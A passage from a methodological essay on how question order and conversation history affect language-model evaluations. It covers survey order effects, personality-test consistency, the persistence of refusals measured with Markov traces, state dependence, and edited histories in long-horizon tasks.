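For people in general, though, copying is a poor explanation. It always pulls the two rates together, so it can't produce the widening gap between Gingrich and Dole. It would also make order effects proportional to the difference between the first-position rates, but Kang notes that Wang and colleagues found almost no such relation (a correlation of 0.04). Copying is a much more plausible explanation when a language model has its own answers in the context.

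### Testing the equality on a language model

Kang tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model, on 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from old surveys, three were survey pairs with the names changed, and five were new. Kang read the model's probabilities for the two possible answers instead of drawing answers at random. He put "yes" into the conversation as the model's reply to the first question and measured the probabilities for the second, then did the same with "no". Multiplying the probability of each first answer by the probability of each second answer given that first one produces the four cells of a table like Gallup's.

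With a tolerance of 0.02 for $q$, five pairs satisfied the equality and 13 violated it. These results provide little information because the answers to 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated, meaning that at more than half of the measured points the model gave one answer a probability above 99%. If every answer were certain, the chance of different answers would be 0 or 1 in each order, and $q$ could only be −1, 0 or 1. A model that answered yes to both questions in one order and no to both in the other would have a $q$ of 0 and satisfy the equality.

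One pair came close to this. In one order the model always answered no to both questions, and in the other it answered yes to both 39% of the time and no to both otherwise. Both yes rates moved by 39 points, but $q$ was zero. Another pair failed with a $q$ of −0.023 even though neither yes rate moved by more than 2.4 points. The Gallup poll could not have detected a deviation this small. It could have detected 11 of the 13 violations, but many of those reflect flips from one near-certain answer to the other.

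Thirteen of the pairs labeled the answers A and B. Swapping the letters changed the verdict for four pairs, and for one pair it moved $q$ from −0.56 to +0.92. Telling the model to answer as a survey respondent didn't help much either, since seven of the eight pairs Kang tried this way remained saturated.

A less saturated model would still differ from a population. Gallup's 50% describes a mixture of people, many with firm opinions. A model with one fixed prompt is closer to a single respondent, and a thousand random draws from it are like a thousand answers from that respondent. Kang suggests mixing several personas or models in the same proportions for both question orders. The results for each persona or model should then appear separately, because violations in opposite directions can cancel out in the combined results.

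### Personality items with and without a history

In an early study of GPT-3.5, *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) gave the model a 44-item personality test in 2,500 variants and judged its scores reliable. They found no obvious effect from the order of the answer options. They shuffled the questions in every variant, so although the results made question order look unimportant, they never compared one order with another. They also cited as evidence of consistency that the model's scores varied less across variants than people's scores do across a population. A fairer comparison would be with how much one person's scores vary over repeated tests.

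*CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) directly compared fresh contexts with a continuing session. Seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, rated 120 statements such as "You love to daydream" on a five-point scale from very accurate to very inaccurate. Each model took three versions of the test that differed in one respect, such as the wording of the options, and the researchers counted the items that got the same score all three times.

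Conversation history raised a model's agreement with itself in 26 of the 35 comparisons that varied something, such as the wording of the options or the instructions. With reworded options, GPT-3.5-Turbo agreed with itself on 12% of items in fresh contexts and on 70% in a session. But when the instructions changed, GPT-4-Turbo's agreement fell from 53% in fresh contexts to 33% in a session. These two models also showed the largest shifts in their personality profiles between the two settings, so a session could make a model's answers more consistent while also changing its score.

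The order of the items affected some models' profiles. Sandhan and colleagues ordered the items randomly, grouped them by trait, or rotated through the five traits. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo kept similar profiles across the three orders, but the profiles of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B changed considerably, especially when items were grouped by trait.

### Consistency that comes from copying

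To see where the agreement came from, Sandhan and colleagues replaced every earlier answer in the history with the middle option, "neither accurate nor inaccurate". The models normally chose this option two or three times in 120 items. With the false history, the two GPT models chose it about 30 to 35 times, and Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B chose it every time. The earlier answers evidently served as examples of how to answer.

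Copying can make a questionnaire look better than it is. Psychologists often report its internal consistency as Cronbach's alpha. For $m$ items with equal variances and an average correlation of $\rho$ between them across respondents,

$$\alpha=\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The denominator in the formula for alpha is the design effect. With ten items and $\rho=0.1$, alpha is 0.53 and the ten answers are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones. If copying raises $\rho$ to 0.4, alpha rises to 0.87, which most psychologists would call good, but the answers are equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. Alpha is meant to reflect correlation from a shared trait, but the formula can't distinguish this from correlation caused by the session. A researcher can separate the two by giving the same simulated respondents each item in its own fresh context and computing alpha again.

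Reverse-scored items provide another check. "Love to daydream" counts towards openness and "Do not like poetry" counts against it. A model that copies its previous option letter gets 5 on one and 1 on the other. If a trait has equal numbers of both kinds of item, the model's score is 3.0 in every session, which is stable but contains no information about the trait.

Sandhan and colleagues also had models play 32 fictional characters whose personalities human annotators had rated. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, adding the history raised the share of answers that were identical across three runs from 35% to 51%. The average error against the human ratings fell only from 6.94 to 6.45, compared with 8.21 for random answers.

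A model may describe itself consistently even as its behaviour changes. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models with strongly marked personas rated themselves almost the same at turn 18 as at turn 6, with an average change of +0.20. But observers' ratings of how strongly the persona showed in the conversation fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described the persona.

### Random order in a simulated Korean survey

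In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash answer a media survey as thousands of invented Korean personas. Each persona received 36 items in one prompt. Although this is a single turn, the model writes its answers in sequence, so later answers can depend on earlier ones.

In the order experiment, 1,141 personas answered the questionnaire three times in the same fixed order and once in a random order drawn separately for each persona. The last two columns of the table give the share of personas whose answer changed.

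| Service used | Real survey | Fixed order | Random order | Changed, fixed to random | Changed, fixed to fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-form video | 69.8% | 33.4% | 60.1% | 32.1% | 13.6% |
| Paid subscriptions | 22.9% | 40.1% | 49.8% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Generative AI | 13.8% | 41.1% | 46.9% | 11.1% | 5.3% |
| Social networks | 61.4% | 49.5% | 53.2% | 10.5% | 7.1% |

The question about short-form video shows the difference between random variation and an order effect. Between two runs in the fixed order, about 14% of personas changed their answer, but the changes nearly cancelled out and the share answering yes moved by 1.5 points. When the order was random, 32% changed their answer, mostly from no to yes, and the share rose by 26.7 points. Kim and Cho suggest that the question's usual place, right after questions about streaming services and YouTube, may explain part of its low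 rate. A larger panel in the fixed order would have narrowed the margin of error around that 33% rate without removing the order effect.

Random order moved the estimates for short-form video and social networks closer to the real survey results, but moved those for subscriptions and generative AI further away. The average error across eight services fell from 16.8 to 14.8 points, so most of the gap between the model and the Korean public remained.

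### What a score means if it depends on the session

Researchers who treat order as noise can shuffle or counterbalance the questions and average the results, but the average may not describe any actual situation. In the Gallup poll, Clinton's average over both orders was about 54%, a rate he got in neither order. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) argues that if two random orders give different estimates for simulated respondents in a housing study, the pooled number isn't a stable property of the model alone.

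Other researchers regard the response to context as part of what a questionnaire measures. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* argues that order effects are "not biases to be corrected away". Zheng Wang told Inside Science that people put together their opinions on complex issues from the immediate situation. For language models, *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) proposes treating personality as a distribution that shifts with the input. Sandhan and colleagues call testing in fresh contexts the "Disney World test", because it lacks the history that real conversations have.

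That is a good argument for testing with a history, but a history of 119 personality items is hardly more realistic than an empty context. Someone who wants to know whether a tutoring model stays patient should measure its patience after an hour of tutoring. Someone simulating a poll should ask the questions in the poll's order, including any before the ones of interest, because the human figures contain order effects too. A fresh context is the right choice if the aim is to describe how the model answers a question in isolation.

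When no order is clearly the right one, a researcher can report the fresh-context rate alongside the rates under several random orders, with enough sessions per order to separate order effects from chance. The results may not apply to the model's next release. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), which studies how a model's own answers steer its later ones, found evidence that order effects can differ across models, post-training releases and system prompts.

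## Telling persistent behaviour from similar questions

A chatbot that has just refused a request often refuses the next one too. The first refusal may cause the second, because it stays in the context. But people also tend to ask related questions in a row, and a model that refuses to help forge a passport would probably refuse to help forge a visa even in a fresh context. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) looked for persistence in refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear) and hallucination (giving false answers), and concluded that a model that shows one of these behaviours tends to continue it. That is probably true to some extent, but similar questions could account for most of the paper's strongest result.

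### The trace of a transition matrix

Simhi and colleagues put every reply into one of two states, such as refusal and compliance, and model the conversation as a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. They estimate the probabilities by counting how often each state follows each state. One of their datasets is *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a collection of requests that a model might be expected to refuse. The averages for three models on it form this transition matrix:

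| | Next reply refuses | Next reply complies |
|---|---|---|
| After a refusal | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| After compliance | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The trace is the sum of the diagonal from top left to bottom right, here $0.90+0.67=1.57$. If the previous reply made no difference, both rows would contain the same two numbers, $p$ and $1-p$, and the trace would be exactly 1 for any refusal rate. In general, if $a$ is the chance of a refusal after a refusal and $b$ the chance of one after compliance,

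$$\text{trace}=a+(1-b)=1+(a-b)$$

On SORRY-Bench, then, a refusal was 57 percentage points more likely after a refusal than after compliance.

The difference $a-b$ is also the lag-1 autocorrelation if the overall refusal rate $p$ is stable. Since $p=pa+(1-p)b$, we have $a-p=(1-p)(a-b)$. The covariance between neighbouring replies is $pa-p^2=p(1-p)(a-b)$, and dividing it by the variance $p(1-p)$ gives $a-b$.

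A high number on the diagonal isn't enough to show persistence. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, models hallucinated 74% of the time after a hallucination and 62% of the time after a correct answer. Simhi and colleagues take the 74% as a sign that hallucinations reinforce one another, but the models got most of these questions wrong even after a correct answer.

### A hundred conversations per model and dataset

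Simhi and colleagues ran their main experiment on three fairly small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, using six datasets, two for each behaviour. For every pair of model and dataset, they ran 100 conversations of 20 alternating user and model turns, the first of which was a ready-made example. They always selected the most probable next token, so if a model answered the same question differently in two conversations, the difference should have come from the context and not from random sampling.

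To make the conversations coherent, the researchers ordered each dataset by similarity. They started with a random question, then followed each question with the most similar one remaining. Each conversation used a run of consecutive questions.

A program labelled the replies by searching for set phrases, and a manual check of 900 replies found that 6.5% of the labels were wrong. The phrases for refusal include "cannot" and "do not", which are also common in ordinary advice. If such errors cluster by topic, they make the behaviour look more persistent than it is.

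The trace averaged 1.31 across the six datasets. It was 1.57 and 1.59 for the two refusal datasets, 1.33 and 1.14 for sycophancy, and 1.13 and 1.12 for hallucination. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, had traces between 0.99 and 1.40 on the four sycophancy and hallucination datasets.

Simhi and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity at the start of each answer. The angle between the average activity for refusals and for compliant replies was 34 to 67 degrees, while the angle between hallucinations and correct answers was 6 to 14 degrees. Across 18 pairs of model and dataset, larger angles went with larger traces (rank correlation 0.78). The researchers describe this as a "geometric trap". However, the angle measures how sharply a model separates the two kinds of reply, and a model that sharply separates requests it refuses from those it answers would also treat similar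 requests alike. When the researchers shuffled the questions, the angles hardly changed, but the traces fell.

### State dependence and heterogeneity

Labour economists have a similar problem with employment. People who worked last year are more likely to work this year. This may be because experience makes them more employable, or because some people are more inclined or able to work in every year. In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, Heckman (1981) calls the effect of experience true state dependence. He calls lasting differences between people heterogeneity, and the pattern they create spurious state dependence.

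Heckman illustrates the difference with urns of red and black balls, where drawing red means the event happens. Suppose each person has an urn with a different mix and puts every ball back after drawing it. Someone who drew red last time is more likely to draw red again, but only because their urn probably has a larger share of red balls. Now suppose everyone starts with the same mix and adds a red ball after each red draw. In this case, drawing red raises the probability of drawing red the next time.

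Sessions can differ like the urns in the first case. Say that half of an evaluator's sessions have a failure probability of 0.9 at every turn and the other half have 0.3, with no carryover at all. The overall failure rate is 0.6. Two given neighbouring turns both fail with probability $(0.9^2+0.3^2)/2=0.45$ and both succeed with probability $(0.1^2+0.7^2)/2=0.25$. The pooled transition probabilities are therefore

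$$P(\text{fail}\mid\text{fail})=\frac{0.45}{0.6}=0.75,\qquad P(\text{succeed}\mid\text{succeed})=\frac{0.25}{0.4}=0.625$$

The trace is 1.375, although no reply had any influence on the next.

The same calculation works for any mixture of sessions. Let the failure probability vary between sessions with mean $p$ and variance $V$. The average of its square is $p^2+V$, so a failure follows a failure with probability $(p^2+V)/p=p+V/p$. By the same reasoning, a success follows a success with probability $(1-p)+V/(1-p)$. Adding them gives

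$$\text{trace}=1+V\left(\frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{1-p}\right)=1+\frac{V}{p(1-p)}$$

The total variance of a yes-or-no score is $p(1-p)$, so the excess over 1 is the share of variance that lies between sessions, called the intraclass correlation. In the example, this share is $0.09/0.24=0.375$.

Refusals within a session may be correlated because the model's behaviour persists or because the questions are similar. The cause hardly matters for the margin of error of an average, since clustering by session accounts for both. It does matter when deciding whether single prompts can replace sessions. If the questions alone produce the runs of refusals, asking each one in a fresh context would give the same refusal rate, but the rate might differ if one refusal makes later ones more likely (true state dependence).

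Ignoring unmeasured differences between people can greatly overstate the effect of past behaviour. Heckman followed married women aged 45 to 59 over three years, and about 80% of them worked either in every year or in none. In a model that left out unmeasured differences between the women, recent work experience had a coefficient of 1.46 for current employment. Including those differences lowered it to 0.14.

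The sequence of outcomes alone can't distinguish persistent behaviour from similar questions. In *Nonparametric Inference on State Dependence in Unemployment*, Torgovitsky (2019) proves that, without further assumptions, any such data are compatible with no state dependence and also with all of the persistence being state dependence. By adding assumptions, for example that the mix of people who would and wouldn't respond to past unemployment stays stable, he estimates that state dependence accounts for at least 30–40% of four-month persistence in unemployment among high-school-educated men. Unlike an economist, who can't observe the same worker in the same month both with and without a job beforehand, an evaluator can ask a model the same question as many times as necessary.

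### When neighbouring questions share an answer

In the study by Simhi and colleagues, the questions also change within a session. This resembles another of Heckman's urns, in which someone replaces a random part of the contents after every draw, regardless of the colour drawn. Neighbouring draws come from nearly the same mix, so they are correlated, and the correlation weakens as draws get further apart. A list of questions ordered by similarity changes topic gradually in much the same way.

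Simhi and colleagues found that the last reply was much more informative than the replies two or three turns back, which were still somewhat informative. This makes fixed differences between sessions an unlikely explanation. In the example with failure rates of 0.9 and 0.3, the chance of failure is 37.5 points higher after a failure than after a success. When the last turn was a failure, the chance is still 36 points higher if the turn before it was also a failure than if it was a success, so there is almost no decline. But either a drifting topic or carryover that soon fades would produce the decline the researchers observed.

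Without carryover, the amount by which the trace exceeds 1 is the correlation between the answers that neighbouring questions would get in fresh contexts. The average refusal rate on SORRY-Bench was 73%. At that rate, a trace of 1.57 without carryover would require neighbouring requests to get the same fresh-context answer about 83% of the time, compared with 61% for requests paired at random.

That seems quite possible. SORRY-Bench has ten basic requests in each of 44 categories, and Xie and colleagues found that compliance varied widely between categories. On average, 56 models complied with only about 10% of requests concerning harassment or child-related crimes, but most models readily gave legal advice. The benchmark also contains 20 rewordings of every request, for example in slang or technical language. Simhi and colleagues seem to have included these, since they quote a request, written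 in heavy jargon, for a way to bypass a motorcycle's speed limit. If so, a request's closest match was often the same request in different words.

An evaluator could check this with little extra work by asking the model each question once in a fresh context, arranging the answers in the order of the conversations, and computing the trace. Any excess over 1 must then come from the questions. If the real conversations have a higher trace, the difference is evidence that the history affects the answers.

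### Shuffled questions and repeated questions

Simhi and colleagues ran two relevant checks. They shuffled the datasets, and in a separate experiment they compared replies to the same question after different previous replies. The table gives the trace minus 1.

| Dataset | Similar questions together | Shuffled | Same question, different previous reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench (refusal) | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
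| Do-Not-Answer (refusal) | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Sycophancy, user right but unsure | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Sycophancy, user wrong but confident | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Natural Questions (hallucination) | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| TriviaQA (hallucination) | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The researchers interpret the drop after shuffling as a sign that carryover depends on a coherent topic. That may be right, but shuffling also separates similar questions, so the trace would fall even without any carryover. Alternating between two topics weakened the pattern about as much as a full shuffle, but that result is ambiguous for the same reason, because the kind of question changes at every turn.

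The persistence that remains after shuffling is better evidence of carryover, because consecutive questions are no longer related. With about 1,900 transitions per model, chance would typically move a model's trace by about 0.02. The excesses of 0.09 and 0.12, averaged over three models, are too large to be chance, though the models differed considerably on SORRY-Bench.

The comparison of identical questions is the strongest control in the paper. Simhi and colleagues cut each dataset to 200 questions, so that the same ones came up repeatedly, and gave them to Llama. They kept the questions that had followed both kinds of reply, such as a refusal in one conversation and compliance in another. A question's difficulty can't explain a difference between those two cases, as long as each question has the same weight in both. The printed percentages fit such a balanced comparison. The paper appears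 to have switched the labels of the two rows, but this doesn't affect their sum. For Natural Questions, the percentages correspond to 87 and 34 out of 117, so the excess of 0.03 amounts to only four questions. For SORRY-Bench, the excess amounts to 26 questions out of 153.

Holding the question fixed reduces the excess for refusal to less than a third of its original size on SORRY-Bench and less than a tenth on Do-Not-Answer. Much more of the excess for sycophancy remains. Refusal therefore probably ranked as the most persistent behaviour in the study more because the refusal questions were similar than because one refusal strongly leads to the next. The comparison isn't exact, because the last column has only one model, and the most similar question in a pool of 200 is less similar than in a pool of thousands, which would weaken any carryover that requires very similar questions.

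Even this control doesn't show that the previous reply was the cause. The software always chose the most probable token, so the previous reply could differ between conversations only if something before it differed. A string of alarming requests ten turns earlier might make the model more cautious at both of the last two turns, without the first refusal affecting the second. To rule this out, an evaluator has to change only the previous reply in the history.

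The history had some effect, because Llama's replies to the same question sometimes differed between conversations. In the ordered conversations, it refused in some cases but not in others for 10% of the repeated SORRY-Bench requests and 16% of those from Do-Not-Answer. After shuffling, the figures were 8% and 17%. The history therefore changed answers about as often in shuffled conversations, although the average traces for refusal had fallen almost to 1. This suggests that the fall came largely from separating similar questions.

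### A regression with fresh-context rates

An evaluator who is designing a new study can combine several controls in one regression. Let $y_{st}$ be 1 if the model refuses at turn $t$ of session $s$, and let $f_{st}$ be the log-odds that it refuses the same question in a fresh context. Then

$$\operatorname{logit}P(y_{st}=1)=\beta_0+\beta_1 f_{st}+\delta\,y_{s,t-1}+v_s$$

The coefficient $\delta$ is the change in log-odds after a refusal, and $v_s$ is the session effect from the mixed model for benchmarks. If the history has no influence and the fresh-context rates are exact, $\beta_1$ is 1 and every other term is zero.

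Estimating $f_{st}$ requires randomly sampling several answers to each question, because a single answer can't distinguish a refusal rate of 60% from one of 100%. Twenty answers would give a usable estimate for most questions. If all twenty are refusals, the log-odds of refusal are infinite, and a common fix is to add 0.5 to both the number of refusals and the number of compliant answers.

These estimates contain errors, so the covariate doesn't fully control for question difficulty. If similar questions are next to each other, the previous reply is correlated with the difficulty that remains, and the estimate of $\delta$ is too high. Random order prevents this by making the previous question unrelated to the current one.

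Randomizing the order of questions can't detect carryover that occurs only between similar questions. To detect it, the evaluator can choose two requests on the same topic as a borderline request, one that the model nearly always refuses and one that it nearly always answers, and randomly pick which to ask just before the borderline request. If the refusal rate for the borderline request differs between the two cases, the preceding turn caused the difference, though the question and the reply in that turn may both have contributed.

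The session effect $v_s$ accounts for whatever else the turns in a session have in common, such as the user or the system prompt, but it can also absorb real carryover. In the urn with added red balls, people who start out identical can end up with very different proportions of red. Similarly, if an early refusal makes a model more cautious for the whole session, the estimate of $v_s$ may include part of that effect, making the estimate of $\delta$ too small.

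### Nickell bias

One way to include session effects is to give every session its own intercept, so that each reply is compared with its session's average. In short sessions this makes $\delta$ too low, for the same reason that autocorrelations estimated from short conversations are too low. Suppose a model refuses 10 of 20 requests in a session, in random order and with no carryover. Of the 19 other replies, 9 are refusals if the current reply is a refusal and 10 if it complies, so a refusal seems to lower the chance that the next reply is a refusal by $1/19$, or 5.3 percentage points. The difference is the same for any number of refusals $k$ from 1 to 19, because $(k-1)/19-k/19=-1/19$.

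Nickell (1981), in *Biases in Dynamic Models with Fixed Effects*, derived the size of this bias for first-order autoregressive series and showed that adding individuals doesn't remove it if the number of periods stays fixed. With 20 replies, the bias is about as large as the average excess of 0.06 that Simhi and colleagues found after shuffling, so someone who reanalyzed those conversations with a separate intercept for each could easily conclude that there was no carryover. With five replies per session, the bias would be −0.25. The trace in the original study doesn't have this bias because it pools transitions from all conversations and never subtracts a conversation's own average.

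If the questions are in random order, an evaluator can correct for the bias by shuffling the recorded replies within each session many times, keeping each reply paired with its question's fresh-context rate, and rerunning the regression after each shuffle. Shuffling keeps the session averages but removes carryover between turns, so the average coefficient across shuffles shows what the regression would produce without carryover. The correction is negligible for sessions of several hundred turns.

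## Editing the history to find what causes later errors

To test whether one mistake leads to the next, an evaluator can add a mistake to a session's history or remove one, then let the model continue from there. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) used this method to find out why models that perform a simple step almost perfectly still fail when they have to repeat it many times.

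### A running sum with nothing to plan

The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn the user sends one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total. If the total is 57 and the user sends "fault", which has the value −19, the right reply is 38. The dictionary provides the knowledge the model needs and the user's words provide the plan, so the model can fail only at carrying out the steps.

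Sinha and colleagues define three measures. *Turn accuracy* is the share of sessions in which the model updates the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. *Task accuracy* is the share of sessions with no mistake so far. *Horizon length* is the first turn at which task accuracy drops below a chosen level, usually 50%. Suppose a model has reached 67 when the true total is 57, and "fault" (−19) comes next. A reply of 48 counts as correct for turn accuracy, but the session has already failed for task accuracy.

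If every step succeeds independently with the same probability $p$, and the model never corrects a mistake, task accuracy after $H$ steps is $p^H$. Setting this equal to the chosen level $s$ and taking logarithms gives

$$H\ln p=\ln s\quad\Rightarrow\quad H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At $p=0.99$ the 50% horizon is $0.693/0.01005$, or about 69 steps. It is 7 steps at $p=0.9$ and 693 at $p=0.999$. When $p$ is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon, so a small gain on a short benchmark can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

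The measured horizons were much shorter than first-turn accuracy suggests. Sinha and colleagues ran 100 sessions each with Qwen3 and Gemma3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect at turn 1. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. If the per-turn accuracy $p$ were constant, a 15-turn horizon would mean it was only about 95.5%.

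First-turn accuracy is a poor estimate of $p$ here, because the total starts at zero and the first turn requires no real addition. Later additions also get harder, since the total is typically in the hundreds by turn 100. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes a model in which the error rate rises linearly with the number of steps. Even a slow rise shortens the horizon. If the error rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per turn, the horizon is 29 turns, compared with 69 at a constant 1%.

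Earlier mistakes can't explain the short horizon, because a session counts towards task accuracy only until its first mistake, and its history contains no errors until then. After that, mistakes in the history can affect only turn accuracy, which kept falling as sessions went on.

### Histories with a chosen error rate

By turn 100, a session has a longer context than at turn 1 and usually contains more mistakes. To separate the effects of length and mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them would be wrong. If accuracy is lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even with an error-free history, past mistakes can't explain the drop. The histories are all equally long, so context length can't explain any differences in turn-100 accuracy between histories with different shares of wrong answers.

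Both the length of the history and the errors in it affected accuracy. Length affected larger models less, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But even their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because models learn to produce likely continuations, and another wrong sum is a likely continuation of a list of wrong sums. Self-conditioning is a case of state dependence, and the evidence for it comes from an intervention, not from a regression on recorded sessions.

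In this experiment, turn accuracy counts a reply as an error if it corrects a wrong total, because the change from the previous total doesn't match the dictionary. This probably doesn't explain the result for models that answer directly. In a separate test, even the largest of them couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers in one reply, so they could hardly recalculate a hundred-turn total.

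The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same for every error rate, even when all the earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn more independently. The researchers read some of the reasoning and found that it didn't refer to earlier answers.

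Gemma3 models that followed an instruction to think step by step still became less accurate as the history got worse. This version of the experiment is harder to control, because these models stop reasoning unless the history contains their earlier reasoning. If the evaluator changes only the final answers, the reasoning contradicts them, and the experiment then tests how the model handles contradictions. Sinha and colleagues therefore generated flawed reasoning with a program, but the result may then depend on the kind of flaw the program inserts.

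Deleting all but the most recent turns from its context also helped Gemma3 12B keep going for longer. This is possible because the task requires only the latest total. Old turns may often be unnecessary in ordinary conversations too. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) replaced the model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, or kept only the latest exchange, and found that the new replies were often as good as those written with the full history. One reason is that 36.4% of the users' messages made sense without any history.

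### Inherited errors and new errors

A wrong answer in the history may lead the model to carry the wrong value forward or to start making new mistakes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored several parts of a task separately, which makes it easier to tell which has happened.

Serval gave Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model had to state how many records it had processed, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. In 20 runs, the model's count was right at all 8,000 steps, and errors in copying and adding stayed at roughly 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Errors in recognizing duplicates rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, counting each run only until its first such error.

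When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every message, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, while copying and adding showed no clear change. A single score for each step would have hidden this difference.

In a follow-up, Serval edited one past answer at around step 100 to make the count 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. In another 20 runs with the same edit, a reminder of the true count came before each later message, and the model returned to the right number within two steps every time.

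Serval's scoring counts every line with the inflated number as wrong, although turn accuracy would count almost all of them as right because each number is one more than the last. The model had inherited one error and was otherwise counting correctly. With self-conditioning in the running sum, by contrast, the updates themselves go wrong more often. An evaluator who scores both the value and the update can tell an inherited error from self-conditioning.

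### Newer models, and agents that change files and databases

Serval's results come from one family of fairly small models, and Sinha and colleagues' results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) edited histories for newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They point out that the evidence for self-conditioning comes from tasks with no environment. In the running-sum task, the total exists only in the context. Agents also change files and databases, and those changes remain when someone edits the history.

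The first experiment used 319 saved moments at which an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning grid. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from these points with different versions of the history. Recovery is the share of the next two or three unfinished entries, usually including the wrong one, that were correct at the end.

| History given to the model | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
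| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful information | 51% |
| Unedited, plus a note giving the error and the correct value | 66% |

Rewriting the history to contain the correct value lowered recovery, because the grid still held the wrong value and the history gave the model no reason to fix it. That can't be the whole explanation, since more of the loss came from the other entries than from the entry that had been wrong.

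In the second experiment, the researchers varied both the history and the database. An agent had changed a database, and the history contained a message that the change had either succeeded or failed. When the researchers had undone the change, the models completed the whole task 28% of the time after a success message and 45% after a failure message. When the change was still in place, the figures were 49% and 38%. So the same edit to the message could help or hurt, depending on the state of the database. However, the messages differed in more than whether they were true, because only the failure message stated explicitly that no data had changed.

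These experiments show that an error-free history is a neutral baseline for an agent only if the evaluator also restores the files and databases to match. Because the experiments altered one past action, they don't show how GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 would respond to a history full of mistakes.

Long chains of dependent steps don't always fail. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model computed an MD5 checksum (a fixed-length code derived from a file's contents) through 196 dependent tool calls. The paper presents this result as evidence against the view that errors inevitably compound.

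### Two estimands that can rank models differently

Evaluators face a similar choice whenever they test a model late in a conversation. They can write the earlier turns in advance and give every model the same past, or let each model produce its own. Let $Y_m(h)$ be model $m$'s expected score at turn 20 after history $h$. The two designs estimate

$$\text{scripted}=\mathrm{E}_{h\sim Q}\left[Y_m(h)\right],\qquad\text{live}=\mathrm{E}_{h\sim P_m}\left[Y_m(h)\right]$$

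The evaluator chooses $Q$, the distribution of scripted histories, and uses it for every model. $P_m$ is the distribution of histories that model $m$ produces itself. In the scripted design, a difference between two models comes only from how they respond to a given past. The difference in the live design also includes the effect of the different pasts they create, so it is the total effect of choosing one model over the other.

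Suppose a history is either clean or contains a serious mistake. Model A is very accurate after a clean history but performs badly after a mistake. Model B performs well after a mistake but makes more mistakes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at turn 20 after a clean history | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy at turn 20 after a flawed history | 60% | 80% |
| Share of its own histories that are clean | 90% | 40% |
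| Scripted score, half the scripts clean | 75% | 82.5% |
| Live score | 87% | 82% |

B wins by 7.5 points with the scripts, and A wins by 5 points in live sessions. Both results are correct, but the live score is relevant to a company that will use one model from start to finish, while the scripted score is relevant if the model will take over conversations from other models or people, provided the scripts resemble those conversations. If all the scripts were clean, A would win the scripted comparison too, so an evaluator has to report what was in them.

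To find out where A's live advantage comes from, the evaluator can have each model continue the other's sessions. A would score 72% on B's histories and lose by 10 points, but it wins by 2.5 points on its own. Its advantage therefore depends on having fewer earlier errors in its histories.

Scripts also change the unit of analysis. A thousand replies to a single script are independent attempts at turn 20, but they cover only one history, so the script is the cluster for conclusions about histories in general. Using the same scripts for every model lets the evaluator make paired comparisons.

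### Preset replies in RMTBench

*RMTBench* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two designs directly. It tests how well models play characters such as Socrates in conversations of more than 20 turns. Both designs use the same fixed user messages. In the main test, the model writes all the character's replies. In the comparison, its context contains earlier replies by ChatGPT-4o. The table gives the average English scores across the seven qualities the benchmark measures.

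| Model | Own replies in the history | ChatGPT-4o's replies in the history | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.0 | 80.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.9 | 78.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.7 | 73.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.3 | 76.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.7 | 72.7 | 7.0 |

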